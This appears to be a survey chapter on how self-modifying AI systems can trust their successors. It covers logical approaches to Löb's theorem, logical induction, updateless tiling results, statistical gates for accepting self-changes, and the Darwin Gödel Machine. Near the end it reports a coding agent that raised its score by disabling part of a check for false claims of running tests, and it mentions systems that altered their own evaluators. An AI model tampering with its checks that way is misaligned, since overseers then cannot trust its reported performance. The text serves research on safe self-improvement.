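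With one further axiom declaring its main axioms assertible, a system with Weaver's axioms can prove that everything it proves is assertible, by working through any proof line by line. If the arithmetic it starts from is true, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that such a statement is assertible. Consistent arithmetic is not enough, because a system that starts from Peano arithmetic plus the false claim that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

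Weaver then lets the planner act on Assertible(P) in any way that P would permit. This closes the gap left by the rule that accepted □P in place of P. When the planner proves that A(n) has a proof for every n, it can now infer that every A(n) is assertible. One of the axioms then implies that "A(n) for every n" is assertible, and the planner may act on that.

So far, the assistant only reports theorems. Permission to act on its own is harder to give, because the planner would have to approve in advance every judgement the successor might make. Weaver's simplest answer is to forbid the successor to act. It can reason at any speed, but the planner decides what to do with each result. In a program that modifies itself, he suggests, this could mean restricting which parts of the code the program may rewrite. The part that acts then stays fixed, so the program cannot improve it. For example, a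 planner could install ever faster searchers for proofs about routes, but it could not improve the way it sends out the vans.

He also describes a chain in which every agent acts. Its first agent needs to prove only that an act makes it assertible that it is assertible, and so on κ₁ times over, that the goal will be achieved. Its successor needs κ₂ layers, the next agent κ₃, and every number is one larger than the next:

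κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, …

A proof by the successor gives κ₂ layers. Trusting that proof adds one more, for a total of κ₁, so the first agent may build the successor. No ordinary whole number can start an endless descending list, but the axioms are still consistent, because any contradiction would use only finitely many of the equations, and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of them. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number.

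### Knowing without knowing that you know

Weaver gives up release and keeps self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach keeps the corresponding axiom for knowledge, that whatever an agent knows is true. He drops a different condition that Löb's proof needs, □P → □□P, so his agents can know something without knowing that they know it. In his preferred logic, an agent believes P only if it considers it possible that it knows P. Requiring it to believe that it knows P instead would restore the dropped condition for beliefs, and Löb's theorem with it.

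Dropping the condition □P → □□P blocks Löb's proof, but the philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a shorter argument in 1960 that does not use it. Let K be the sentence "the agent does not know K". If the agent knew K, then K would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know K. This is K itself, so K is proved. Ahrenbach keeps the rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent does know K, which is a contradiction.

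His counterexamples show that Löb's theorem does not follow from the axioms alone, but not that the axioms stay consistent once sentences can refer to themselves, which is the case he set out to handle. The argument does not apply to his treatment of belief, because beliefs can be false. For knowledge, a designer would have to give up something more, such as the agent's knowledge of everything provable.

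### Milawa

Milawa, a theorem prover that the computer scientist Jared Davis built, comes close to Weaver's second agent. Each of its later proof checkers verifies arguments and does nothing else. It starts with a checker that accepts only tiny logical steps, which is easy to trust but makes proofs enormously long. The user then writes a more capable checker that accepts larger steps and gets the existing one to verify this claim:

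If the new checker accepts a proof of P, then P has a proof in the original small steps.

Milawa can then switch to the new checker and use it to verify a more capable one. Later checkers accept in a single step results that would have required a long proof in the original, such as the simplification of a whole formula using known equations.

*The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) uses HOL4, a separate theorem prover, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the 2,000 lines of Lisp in its kernel follow that logic. It combines these proofs with a verified program for running Lisp, so the resulting theorem covers the machine code that the computer executes. When Milawa runs on that program, it prints only true theorems.

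This tower of checkers is consistent with Löb's theorem, even though each checker approves a more capable one. The claim that Milawa verifies concludes only that P has a proof (□P), not P itself. The kernel takes the step from □P to P, because it is programmed to accept P once a verified checker has accepted it. Milawa's logic never has to prove that this step is safe. That was proved separately in HOL4, which has a stronger logic but cannot in turn prove its own soundness.

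The later checkers also prove nothing that the original one could not, though their proofs are shorter. Each checker can therefore trust the next without the weakening at each step that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found, because no checker has to prove that its successor's theorems are true.

This result means the delivery planner could replace its proof checker many times without any loss of strength, as long as it verified each replacement and never added an axiom. The checkers in Milawa were not self-improving, since people wrote them and guided the proofs. The result also doesn't cover a successor that acts, because the planner would still have to infer "every act will be safe" from "every act will have a proof of safety".

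### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

A planner that reasons with probabilities does not need certainty about its successor, but it still has to be able to reason about its own probabilities. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, asked how accurately it could know them. Their reflection principle applies to every statement φ and all fractions a and b:

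If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

The inner P is a symbol the planner uses in its own language to describe its probabilities. Suppose the planner assigns probability 0.7 to a bridge being open tomorrow. The principle makes the planner certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.699 and 0.701, but not that it is exactly 0.7.

The small gap is what avoids the liar paradox. Let G be the sentence "the planner gives G a probability below 0.5".

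- If P(G) were 0.3, the planner would be certain that P(G) lies between 0.2 and 0.4. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were 0.8, the planner would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
- If P(G) is 0.5, the planner is certain that P(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and within any narrower range around 0.5. None of these ranges settles whether P(G) is below 0.5, so the planner can give that a probability of 0.5.

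An exact principle would make the planner certain that P(G) is 0.5. The planner would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would have to be 0. Leaving the endpoints open removes this contradiction.

Christiano and colleagues proved that probabilities obeying the principle exist, and that they can assign probability 1 to every theorem of a consistent theory. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that a solution exists without giving a way to compute it. Demski and colleagues note that the resulting system is not computationally feasible.

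The principle also concerns self-knowledge, which is different from trust. A planner might know very precisely that it gives the bridge a 0.9 chance of being open and still be wrong about bridges most of the time. To trust its successor, it needs a reason to think the successor's probabilities will be accurate.

### Trusting later beliefs

*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), gives such a reason for a reasoner that keeps learning which mathematical and logical statements are true. The reasoner's probabilities work like market prices. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and its price on day n is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement that day.

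The usual test of rational probabilities is that nobody can offer a set of bets that is certain to take the reasoner's money. Demski and colleagues explain that this is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker who knew every consequence of the reasoner's beliefs could exploit it before it had worked them out. A logical inductor only has to prevent traders whose strategies a computer can work out reasonably quickly from making unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

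Garrabrant and colleagues derive a self-trust theorem from this requirement. Let f(n) be some day after day n, φₙ a statement and pₙ a probability. The theorem states that:

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)]

Eₙ is the expected value on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Ind is 0 when the later probability is at or below pₙ and rises gradually to 1 over a narrow band just above pₙ. This gradual rise serves the same purpose as the open endpoints in the reflection principle. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left side shrinks to zero as n grows.

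If the reasoner assumes that it will give a statement a probability above 0.9 next month, then under that assumption it gives the statement a probability of at least about 0.9 today. It trusts its later beliefs without knowing what they will be, which is not possible in a theory based on proof.

The theorem is asymptotic, so it does not establish when the trust becomes reliable. The shortfall could be large for the first million days. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has had no time to make them coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets their requirement, but it is far too slow for practical use.

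The theorem also covers only beliefs, not actions. A planner may trust tomorrow's estimate that a bridge will be open and still doubt that tomorrow's planner will choose a sensible route. To trust that choice, it would also need to know how the later planner estimates the results of routes it does not take and how it chooses between routes.

Finally, the later beliefs belong to the same reasoner. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from a research training programme, describes Demski's more recent work on when one logical inductor should trust another. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other progress by AI.

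### Agents with no reason to rewrite their decisions

In *seeking collaborators*, Demski calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification. Demski and colleagues say an agent trusts a later decision if it would not prefer to modify how that decision is made. A design tiles if the agent, when making earlier decisions, trusts its later ones.

Agents that judge every option by what they know at the time fail this test in some situations. Suppose someone who can perfectly predict such an agent's choices flips a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $10. On tails, he pays it $100, but only if it would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, being willing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying would only lose the agent $10, so it refuses. Before the flip, it would therefore want to rewrite itself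 into an agent that pays.

Updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the motive for this rewrite. An updateless planner takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays the $10 without needing to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues prove three tiling results for such agents. All three assume a fair world, in which outcomes depend on how an agent behaves and not on how its code produces that behaviour. Others can still predict the agent's choices in a fair world. For example, a planner whose loading bay was under threat could follow a policy of retaliating without adding a bonus for retaliation to its score.

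An agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because some policy without self-modification produces the same behavior and has the same value. The proof takes two lines. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because a single choice covering every situation leaves no later decision to trust, and because no powerful agent could plan everything in advance.

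A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the planner must pick the north or south depot on each of two mornings, without remembering its first choice. The firm earns $10 if it picks north both times, $5 if it picks south both times, and nothing otherwise. If the planner starts out 80 per cent confident that its other choice will be south, then south is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and north only 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore picks south, though it would rewrite its other choice if that secured the $10. Demski and colleagues can rule out such cases by assuming that the agent's decisions are good, but they admit that the agent then trusts itself only because of that assumption.

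Demski and colleagues' best result gets closer to real self-trust. The agent knows the rule by which it will decide later but not what it will decide, and it still never strictly prefers to modify itself. However, the result depends on severe assumptions. A modification may change the response to only one observation and may not cause further modifications. The agent must also expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option available, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They concede that this assumption nearly violates the aim of trusting a successor without predicting it.

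"Never strictly prefers" allows ties. An indifferent agent might still modify itself, as the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues could, but it would expect to lose nothing by doing so.

Logical induction could in principle replace these assumptions with beliefs that a limited reasoner could hold, but it does not fit updateless decisions well. An updateless planner relies on its earliest beliefs, which are a logical inductor's worst. It also has to weigh every belief state it might later be in, but a sentence listing all the inductor's present probabilities is much longer than any sentence to which it has so far assigned a probability. Demski and colleagues sketch possible repairs and conjecture that these repairs will lead to a tiling theorem.

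*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to their theorem, takes a different approach to the chess-move assumption. It lets the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by up to ε, and shows that the agent then prefers a self-modification by at most ε. The error does not grow, much as Tětek and colleagues found for errors of knowledge. The follow-up also argues that the average error of a suitable learning agent tends to zero over time. One version of the argument requires the agent's choices in different situations to be independent in a certain sense, while another drops that condition but requires the agent to explore.

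An average that tends to zero still allows serious errors. Suppose the planner made a bad choice on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By day 1,048,576 it would have made 21 bad choices, on about 0.002 per cent of days, and it would keep making them forever. A firm could tolerate 21 days of poor routes, but a single bad rewrite might be permanent. Learning helps least with permanent changes because, as Demski and colleagues observe, no agent sees all the consequences of such a change in a finite time.

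### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Kind of agent | What it trusts | Strength of the guarantee | Finite or asymptotic | Built or only proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric polymorphism | Acts only on proofs | A successor of the same design | Nothing goes wrong for κ days, with κ unspecified | Finite, at every step | Only proved |
| Sequence of sound theories | Acts only on proofs | That the successor's theory is consistent | Promises that something never happens are true | Finite, at every step | Only proved |
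| Weaver's assistant | One agent thinks, another acts | Each theorem the assistant reports | As good as a proof, if the arithmetic is true | Finite | Only proved |
| Ahrenbach's logics | Has knowledge and beliefs | Its own knowledge | Contradictory for knowledge once sentences refer to themselves | Does not involve time | On paper only |
| Milawa | Checks proofs and does not act | A more capable checker | Accepts only what the original checker could | Finite | Built and verified |
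| Probabilistic reflection | Ideal reasoner | Its view of its own probabilities | Accurate to any margin, but never exact | Does not involve time | Only proved, with no way to compute it |
| Logical induction | Learner with beliefs | Its own later beliefs | At least as confident, in the limit | Asymptotic | Algorithm exists but is too slow to use |
| Demski and colleagues | Updateless, maximizes expected utility | Its own later decisions | Never strictly prefers a limited self-modification | Finite | Only proved |
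| *Tiling Without Omniscience* | Updateless learner | Its own later decisions | Average preference for self-modification tends to zero | Asymptotic | On paper only |

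## Accepting changes on statistical evidence

In practice, programs that rewrite themselves adopt changes because measurements suggest they help, without proof that they do. Measurements can mislead, so these programs need a rule for how much evidence is enough.

### Undoing changes that do not pay

Schmidhuber worked on this problem in the 1990s, before he designed the Gödel machine. His success-story algorithm lets a system change itself without advance approval, then undoes any change that did not lead to a lasting rise in reward per unit of time.

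The algorithm keeps a list of the changes still in force, with a copy of whatever each one replaced. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be the times of the surviving changes, oldest first. At each checkpoint the averages must satisfy

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < (R(t) − R(v₂))/(t − v₂) < …

The average reward since each change must be higher than the average since the change before it. If it is not, the algorithm undoes the most recent change and checks again.

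Suppose the delivery planner earns a point for each parcel it delivers on time. It earns 80 points a day for ten days, makes change A, and earns 90 a day for the next ten. It then makes change B and earns 87 a day. The algorithm undoes B on day 30. It then snows for ten days, and the planner earns only 60 a day.

| Checkpoint | Average since start | Since A | Since B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
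| Day 20 | 85 | 90 | | A stays |
| Day 30 | 85.7 | 88.5 | 87 | B goes |
| Day 40 | 79.3 | 79 | | A goes |

The day 30 decision is sensible because the planner did better with A alone. The day 40 decision is probably a mistake, because the snow would have delayed parcels under any strategy. Good weather could also lead the algorithm to keep a harmful change. The algorithm compares different periods, so it cannot separate the effect of a change from anything else that happened at the same time.

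The algorithm's advantage is that one rule covers changes of every order. If a rewritten tuner makes poor revisions for months, the average reward since the rewrite falls, and the algorithm restores the old tuner. But each bad change affects the firm until the next checkpoint, and the algorithm works only if the planner's changes to itself leave the saved copies and reward records intact.

### Why a higher score is not enough

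A gate that replays the same orders under the old and new strategies removes the effect of the weather. The simplest version, a greedy gate, accepts any change that scores higher.

Suppose the tuner proposes 100 changes that make no real difference. Chance alone will make about half of them score higher. A stricter test might pass a worthless change only 5 per cent of the time. About five of the 100 will still pass, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. An error rate acceptable for a single decision is therefore too high for a system that tests a new change every night.

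A system can also accept a harmful change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes an agent that writes programs and revises its own instructions. One revision included an instruction to stop once its program would pass the first example supplied with a problem. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5 to 64.5 per cent, so a greedy gate accepted the revision. On 300 separate test problems, the average fell from 75.1 to 67.0 per cent.

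One of those problems asked for the smallest and largest possible number of days off in a Martian year of *n* days, with two days off in every seven. The first example had 14 days, exactly two weeks. The revised agent's program got that example right but, unlike the old agent's, left out the extra days off that a partial week can add. The validation evidence for the revision was very weak. If six scores had moved up or down at random, at least four would have risen about 34 per cent of the time.

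Reusing test items also introduces bias, because later proposals can depend on what the system learned from those items. In a stress test, Gao and colleagues used the same 20 questions to generate proposals and to judge them. The average validation score rose by 24.4 points. On 100 other questions, the gain peaked at 5.1 points after the first round, and by the tenth round the agent scored 2.2 points lower than at the start.

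In one of these runs, the agent stored the answer to a validation question about a Lady Gaga album, which helped when the same question came up again. But it also retrieved this memory for other questions containing the word "album", which reduced the number of source paragraphs it could read. For a question about a South Korean band's album, it lost a paragraph it needed. The update lowered the test score from 54.6 to 48.0 per cent; 13 answers got worse and none improved.

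### An error budget for the whole sequence

The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues first proposed in 2025, gives the whole sequence of changes a single error budget δ. One way to divide it is to let the *k*th test wrongly accept a change with probability at most

αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1))

With δ = 0.05, the first test may have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of error, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth 0.045 per cent. These limits never add up to more than 5 per cent, however many tests follow. The chance that at least one test is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5 per cent. This holds even if the tests are not independent.

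Accepting a change that has no effect counts as an error here. If the score keeps the same meaning and only accepted changes alter the system, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that the system's true score never falls from one version to the next. This does not guarantee that the score will ever rise.

For each test, the system may use any data to pick a candidate, but it must then freeze the candidate, set aside the next share of the budget, and only afterwards look at fresh evidence. Failed tests use up their shares too, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

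The evidence can take the form of an e-value, a number that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the change is not an improvement. It works like money in a bet. Start with £1 and stake a fraction λ of it on the candidate at each test item. If Xᵢ is the candidate's score minus the old version's on item *i*, somewhere between −1 and 1, the money after *n* items is

Eₙ = (1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂) … (1 + λXₙ)

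Betting on a worthless change makes no profit on average, so the chance that a £1 stake ever grows to £20 is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise, a bettor who stopped at £20 would profit on average. The gate can therefore check after every item and accept the change as soon as the money reaches 1/αₖ. Repeated checking would invalidate an ordinary test designed for a fixed number of items.

For the planner, let X be 1 when only the new strategy delivers a parcel on time, −1 when only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.5, each win multiplies the money by 1.5 and each loss halves it. A test at the 5 per cent level needs £20, which takes eight wins without a loss. The tenth test in the sequence needs £2,200, which takes 19 wins without a loss.

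### What the error budget costs

A test with a smaller share of the allowed error needs more evidence, though the requirement grows slowly. By Wu and colleagues' formula for one simple test, about 59,000 items on the first test and 92,000 on the tenth are sufficient for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of two percentage points. The size of the gain affects the sample much more than the test's place in the sequence, because halving the gain quadruples the sample.

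Wu and colleagues tested the Statistical Gödel Machine on a program that estimates areas under curves and can change how finely it divides each curve. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals. A quick screening test alone accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5 per cent of the sequences. The full method accepted no such changes, and its final success rate was 77.7 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent for screening alone, but it used almost nine times as many evaluations. Testing each change separately at the 5 per cent level also produced no errors and used slightly fewer evaluations than the full method. When the researchers required more precise area estimates, screening alone produced no errors either and reached the same final success rate as the full method.

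In a synthetic experiment, the shared budget cut the proportion of sequences with an error from between 3 and 4 per cent to 0.2 per cent or less. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and the system ended with a lower score because the stricter gate also rejected useful changes.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to a system that learns in a short experiment with an image classifier. In each of two rounds, they trained three candidates at different learning rates and picked the one that did best on development data. The first pick beat its parent by 11.9 points on fresh draws from a fixed pool of images, and the gate accepted it. The second had led its parent by 0.43 points on the development data, but on 25,000 fresh draws it fixed 401 of its parent's errors and made 405 new ones, so the gate rejected it. Picking the best of three had probably exaggerated its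 advantage. Two decisions are too few to show how often such a gate errs. Wu and colleagues now treat the longer learning runs from their earlier work as exploratory, because the reported evidence does not show that those changes passed a valid test.

Over a very long life, the budget can stop a system from improving. Suppose every possible test result is at most 1,000 times as likely with a good candidate as with a worthless one. The chance of accepting the *k*th candidate is then at most 1,000 × αₖ, and the expected number of acceptances over all time is at most 1,000 × 0.05, or 50, even if every candidate is good. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. A system can avoid the limit by collecting more evidence for later tests. Refilling the budget would also allow more changes, but the original guarantee would no longer cover the system's whole life.

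### Limiting the share of harmful changes

Gao and colleagues accept some errors in exchange for more improvement. Their gate, TRUST, limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of harmful changes among those the gate accepts. A change counts as harmful if it lowers the true score by at least a chosen tolerance ε:

FER = E[harmful changes accepted / all changes accepted]

The share is zero if the gate accepts nothing.

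TRUST also bets on each candidate and accepts it once its betting wealth reaches 1/α, but it bets against the claim that the candidate's performance drops by ε or more. With ε set at 10 points, even a tie counts in the candidate's favour, since a tie is better than a 10-point loss.

The other difference is that each acceptance makes later tests easier to pass. If the gate has already accepted *R* changes, another acceptance will make up at most 1/(R + 1) of the final total. A test at level α therefore adds at most α/(R + 1) to the expected share of harmful changes, and TRUST deducts that amount from its budget *q*. For example, a budget of 0.30 split equally over 30 rounds allows 0.01 per round. Before any acceptances, this allows a test at the 1 per cent level, which needs £100. After four acceptances, the same amount allows a test at the 5 per cent level, which needs £20.

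A language model can read each proposal and its history and assign more of the budget to the promising ones. The model's mistakes cannot break the guarantee, because TRUST fixes each level before it receives the evidence and never allocates more than *q* in total. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9 per cent with the language model and 43.8 per cent without it, but each score had a standard error of more than one percentage point, so the benefit is uncertain.

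By the theorem, the false evolution rate is at most *q*, provided that reusing test items does not make harmful candidates look too much better than they are. TRUST draws items from a fixed pool, so later rounds can include items that influenced earlier proposals. To account for this, it raises its standard of evidence by β, weighted by the chance that the next item has already been used. In the main experiments, ε was 10 points and β was 0.01, which corresponds to a score difference of two percentage points. The bound therefore requires that a change whose true loss is 10 points or more still loses at least 8 points on average on reused items.

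That is a strong assumption about a system that learns from its test results. The stress test, which uses far fewer questions, shows that reuse can mislead by much more than two points over several rounds. Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right β from data. Using fresh items in every round would remove the need for the assumption but use up data much faster.

### How the gates performed

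Gao and colleagues tested five gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models. Each gate ran for 30 rounds in each of five runs per combination, judging each candidate on up to 40 items from a pool of 200. PACE, an earlier gate, also uses betting but tests each change separately at 5 per cent. The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine use different formulas for statistical error. The averages over the six combinations are:

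| Gate | Final gain, points | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Improvements accepted | Largest fall, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 50.6% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Hoeffding) | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Bernstein) | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14.3% | 0.05 |

The error rate that fell from 45.59 to 2.78 per cent counts every accepted change that failed to raise the score on 300 held-out items, including ties. The theorem bounds a different quantity, guaranteeing only that, with the settings in this experiment, no more than 30 per cent of accepted changes on average lose 10 points or more. TRUST therefore did much better than guaranteed. The reported standard errors imply that all its errors came from two of its 30 runs, so 2.78 per cent is a rough estimate.

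TRUST's final gain was only 1.2 points higher than the greedy gate's on average, and the greedy gate gained more in two of the six combinations. All the gates started from instructions with deliberate faults, such as an order to answer every question with the first title on the page. Much of the gain came from repairing those faults, which may be easier than improving a system that already works well.

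The Statistical Gödel Machine did poorly because few candidates could meet its threshold for acceptance. With 40 items, the Hoeffding formula requires a candidate to beat the old version by about 32 points in the first round and 47 points by the tenth, even with the generous total error budget of 50 per cent that Gao and colleagues set. The method needs far larger samples than this experiment allowed, as its use of 25,000 draws for the image classifier suggests.

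TRUST's results also depend heavily on the tolerance, ε. On one benchmark with one model, it accepted nothing when ε was zero and gained 11.6 points when ε was 10 points. The gain was the same when ε was 15 points, but 58 per cent of the accepted changes were not improvements. This is compatible with the theorem, because only losses of 15 points or more count at that setting.

### Any error, or a share of errors

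The Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of making even one error, whereas TRUST limits the average share of accepted changes that are large errors. If a planner accepted 1,000 changes, TRUST's guarantee at the settings above would allow an average of 300 that each lost 10 points or more. With a 5 per cent error budget, the Statistical Gödel Machine would have at least a 95 per cent chance of accepting no change that failed to improve the score.

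TRUST's guarantee does not cover losses below the tolerance. Ten changes that each lost nine percentage points could take the planner from 95 per cent of parcels on time to 5 per cent without any of them counting as harmful. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on medical prediction models that studied this kind of deterioration as "bio-creep".

Limiting the share of harmful changes is reasonable when the firm can undo each error and the successes outweigh the failures, but it works poorly when a single error could be permanent. A change that made the planner 10 points worse would count the same as one that deleted its ability to restore old versions, and the deletion might not count at all if it didn't lower the score enough. A firm could use TRUST for changes to the routing strategy and keep the stricter budget for changes to the tuner and reviewer.

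### Keeping the ability to learn

Both gates evaluate one change at a time. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask whether a long series of approved changes could leave a system unable to learn from its data.

The standard definition of learnability is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A family of predictors is learnable if, for any accuracy and confidence the designer chooses, some fixed number of examples is enough to find a predictor nearly as good as the best in the family. That number must be enough for any process that generates the examples, as long as the process doesn't change.

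Learnability depends on the family's capacity, which the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures. The VC dimension is the largest number of points for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with polynomials. Suppose the planner predicts from the time of an order, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, whether the parcel will be late. It answers "late" whenever

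w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_d xᵈ

is positive. With degree *d* = 1, the answer can change at most once during the day. The planner can fit any pattern for two orders, but it cannot fit "late, on time, late" for three, so the VC dimension is 2. With degree *d*, the answer can change up to *d* times, and the VC dimension is *d* + 1. A polynomial of degree 29 can fit any record of 30 orders placed at different times, including one made by tossing coins. Its perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict the next order.

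Raising the degree by one never makes the best fit to past records worse, because the old polynomials are still available. A tuner that selects for a closer fit may therefore keep raising the degree, and every step will look like an improvement. But changing the method that searches for good weights affects only how the planner moves through the family of polynomials, not the family's capacity.

The theorem concerns the family of all predictors the system could ever reach through its own rule for accepting changes. The guarantee of learning survives self-modification if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. If the planner can never go beyond degree 5, the dimension is 6 and the guarantee holds. If the degree can rise without limit, no number of examples is enough for every case.

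A limit on capacity has to apply to the whole set of versions the tuner can produce, not just to each version separately, because choosing among them is part of the learning. Suppose every version of the planner contains one fixed prediction rule. Each version has a VC dimension of zero, since a single rule can produce only one pattern of answers. But if the tuner can replace that rule with any other, the combined family can fit any data.

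Mathematically, this is the classical theorem about fixed families applied to the set of predictors the system can reach. It is a worst-case result, so unlimited capacity removes the guarantee but does not prove that learning will fail. Large neural networks often predict well even when their capacity seems far too great for the data, and Wang and colleagues do not dispute this. Their stronger result, in which a system keeps expanding until the guarantee disappears, assumes that the system's utility directly rewards greater capacity.

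Any real computer also has finite memory, so its reachable family is finite. A planner limited to a gigabyte could hold at most about 2 to the power of 8 billion different programs, which gives a VC dimension of at most about 8 billion. This satisfies the theorem's condition, but the guarantee is useless to a firm with 10,000 delivery records. Its practical value depends on how large the capacity is compared with the amount of data.

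### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues therefore propose a cap on capacity, K(m), that depends on the number of training examples *m*. A change must pass two gates. All the predictors it makes available must belong to a reference family, chosen in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K(m). And its error on separate validation data must be lower than the old version's by at least

2ε_V + τ

Here ε_V is the largest likely difference between validation error and true error for any predictor in the reference family. The factor of 2 covers the case in which validation underestimates the new version's error and overestimates the old version's. With high probability, every accepted change therefore reduces true error by at least τ, which also limits the number of accepted changes. If the planner starts with an error of 30 per cent, the best predictor in the reference family has an error of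 10 per cent, and τ is 2 percentage points, the gate can accept at most ten changes.

The rule lets a system reuse the same validation data any number of times, because ε_V covers every predictor in the family at once, regardless of which ones the system tries or how it found them. The rule needs no assumption like the one TRUST makes about reused items, but the designers must fix the family, the cap and the margin before anyone looks at the validation data.

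Covering the whole family is expensive. The size of ε_V is proportional to

√((K + log(1/δ))/n)

where *n* is the number of validation items and δ the allowed chance of failure. If the constant of proportionality were 1, a planner with 10,000 validation records, a cap of 10 and δ = 0.05 would need to reduce its measured error by about 7 points plus τ. With a cap of 1,000, it would need 63 points. For a large neural network, the rule would probably reject everything. Designers also have to find a computable upper limit on the capacity of the whole reachable family, which becomes harder when a system can change its code, memory and tools together. Wang and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

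### What must stay fixed

All three guarantees assume that the tasks keep coming from the same distribution. A planner tested on summer orders might adopt a strategy that fails in December. It could also change the distribution itself, since better punctuality might attract customers in districts it has never served. Wu and colleagues warn that starting a new error budget for each period does not solve this, because the evidence within each period must still represent the tasks the system will face.

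The guarantees also apply only to the measured score. A statistical gate would have approved the updates described earlier that raised a time-limited test score while the true score fell, given enough data to confirm each rise. More data reduces uncertainty only about the measured score.

Finally, the system must be unable to alter the gate. The Statistical Gödel Machine keeps its evaluator, test data, acceptance rule and budget records in a protected layer, and a change to any of them needs a separate justification. Some systems have altered their own evaluators, so this protection has to work in practice as well as in the proof. Wang and colleagues point out that a system can have a reason to weaken the capacity gate, since the gate blocks changes that score well on the system's utility function. They suggest either making the gate impossible to change or allowing only changes that preserve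 the capacity limit. The second option needs a way to check that each change does so, and they do not claim to have solved the regress that follows.

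## Programs that rewrite their own method of improvement

A simple way to stop the regress of gates is to prevent the system from changing the test but let it revise everything else, including its method of improvement. Several research groups have built programs like this around large language models. These programs usually leave the model's weights fixed and rewrite the code around the model, such as its prompts, tools and memory.

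### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described the best-known of these programs, which replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests, in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). The program starts with one coding agent, which uses a language model to edit software. In each round, the program picks an agent, which edits a copy of its own code. The program then tests the edited agent on programming tasks and adds it to an archive. Later rounds can start from any agent in the archive, not only the newest or best.

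The archive replaces a strict acceptance test. The machine adds any new agent whose code works, even one that scores worse than its parent. A bad revision does little damage, because the machine seldom picks low-scoring agents as parents and every earlier version remains available.

Over 80 rounds, the score on 50 training tasks rose from 14 to 38 per cent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

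Editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing agents. But the designers wrote the step that selects what to change by hand, and that step stays fixed. It uses the agent's code and the record of a task the agent attempted.

The designers also reported that one agent got around a check on its honesty. Language models sometimes claim to have run tests that they never ran, and the check was meant to detect such claims. The agent raised its score by disabling part of the detection without fixing the underlying problem. It could edit the code that the check depended on, much as EURISKO's heuristics could edit the list of discoverers that their scores depended on.

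### One program for the task and the improvement

Outside programming, a program that gets better at its task, such as writing poetry, does not thereby get better at editing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore made the whole improver editable. A hyperagent is a single Python program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite the whole program, including its own code. The delivery planner would work this way if its strategy and tuner shared one file and the tuner could edit any line of it.

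The starting hyperagent was deliberately crude. Its task agent called a language model once and returned the reply. Its meta agent had a command line, a file editor and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. It also received the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds remaining.

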